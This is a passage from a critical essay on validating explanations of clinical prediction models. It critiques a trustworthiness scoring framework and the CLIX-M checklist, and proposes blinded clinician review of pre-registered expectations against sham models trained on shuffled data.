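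They write, for example, that a model for iron deficiency is more trustworthy if haemoglobin and ferritin rank as its most important inputs. But one of the screening models they cite predicts low ferritin. If a developer accidentally left ferritin among the inputs of such a model, its ranking would look excellent only because the prediction could be calculated directly from the ferritin value.

The framework scores a model's documented design rather than measuring its agreement with clinical knowledge. Every component starts at 10 points and loses one for each relevant design property the model lacks. "Feature Importance Clarity" depends only on whether the model has explainability tools, so a model with such tools keeps all 10 points even if it ranks meaningless features first. The authors state that the scores are estimates from documented designs and leave measurement to future work. But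 the scores also feed into a combined rating called "Clinical Trustworthiness". A hospital manager could easily misread that name, because the rating consists of interpretability and fairness components and has none for overall accuracy.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) separate the questions more clearly in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*. Their checklist has 14 items for researchers to assess and report, including the explanations' purpose, consistency and uncertainty, and whether they capture causes. Clinicians rate an explanation's relevance, coherence with medical reasoning and usefulness for action, each on a four-point scale. Brankovic and colleagues recommend using several experts, because expert reasoning varies, and say that a total across the scales would mean little.

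The checklist's correctness item measures what share of explanations match a known truth, such as the vital sign that triggered an alarm in the team's Brisbane study. This is easy to confuse with faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches what the model computed. As Oh and Jin point out, comparing an explanation with outside facts tests it only if we assume that the model itself tracks those facts. None of the 14 items directly checks faithfulness.

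Brankovic and colleagues recommend showing end users only highly relevant variables that they can act on, with others, such as length of stay, as optional context. This advice could make displays less faithful to the model. A dashboard without variables like length of stay would be more useful to a nurse in a hurry, but for the Brisbane tree model it would omit the leading reason for more than a third of the correct alerts.

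CLIX-M was presented as a provisional checklist and has no pass mark, but the glucose study describes its clinical review as "satisfying the CLIX-M requirement for clinical plausibility". *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that the checklist still needs testing in clinical settings, and that no validated instrument yet measures both an explanation's technical fidelity and its clinical relevance.

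### A test that unsound models could fail

Agreement would be better evidence if clinicians wrote down their expectations before anyone trained the model. They would state the direction and rough shape of each important effect and specify which results would count against the model. Gennatas and colleagues came close to this when they collected risk ratings from clinicians who had not seen the death rates.

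The choice of expectations matters as much as the timing. Checking that risk rises with age is of little use, because nearly every model learns this. A much better check is whether risk rises with the lactate result among patients who all had the test, because a model that learned mainly from which tests were ordered would fail it. Predictions for simulated patients could supply more expectations of this kind.

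Several clinicians would then judge the explanations separately, so that researchers could measure how much the clinicians agree. The clinicians would not know which explanations came from the real model and which came from scrambled models. This idea is based on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tested methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a neural network's output. In one test, the team replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network, which memorised more than 95% of the false labels but could only guess on new images. If an explanation stays the same after such a change, it cannot be describing what the original network learned.

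Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM gave the same result however many layers the team randomised. Integrated gradients was harder to judge. The outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised several layers. The rank correlation with the original explanation stayed high when the calculation ignored signs, but fell to zero almost at once when it included them. Ranking features by the average size of their attributions also ignores signs, so these rankings might look similarly unchanged.

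The results of these tests depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation passed on specially designed tasks. A sham test for an intensive care model should therefore use the same records and outcome as the real model. Researchers would shuffle the death labels among the training patients, retrain the model and mix its rankings with the real model's.

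The share of sham rankings that clinicians accept estimates the pass rate of unsound models, which matters most in the calculation above. If they accept 70%, a sensible ranking raises a 50% belief that the model is sound to 56%, as before. If they accept only 20%, and 90% of sound models still pass, the belief rises to 82%. A reliable estimate needs many shams. If clinicians accept 14 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%, but if they accept 140 out of 200, the range narrows to 63% to 76%.

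Detecting models trained on shuffled deaths is a weak test, however, because an ordinary accuracy test would catch them too. The dangerous models are accurate ones that learned from the care patients received. Researchers could imitate them by leaving the deaths unchanged and shuffling the lactate results among the patients who had the test. The lactate feature would then still show which patients doctors had worried about, but nothing about the patients' blood. Lactate might well still rank near the top, and clinicians would have no reason to object. Checking the expectation about tested patients would expose the fault, because their predicted risk would no longer rise with lactate.
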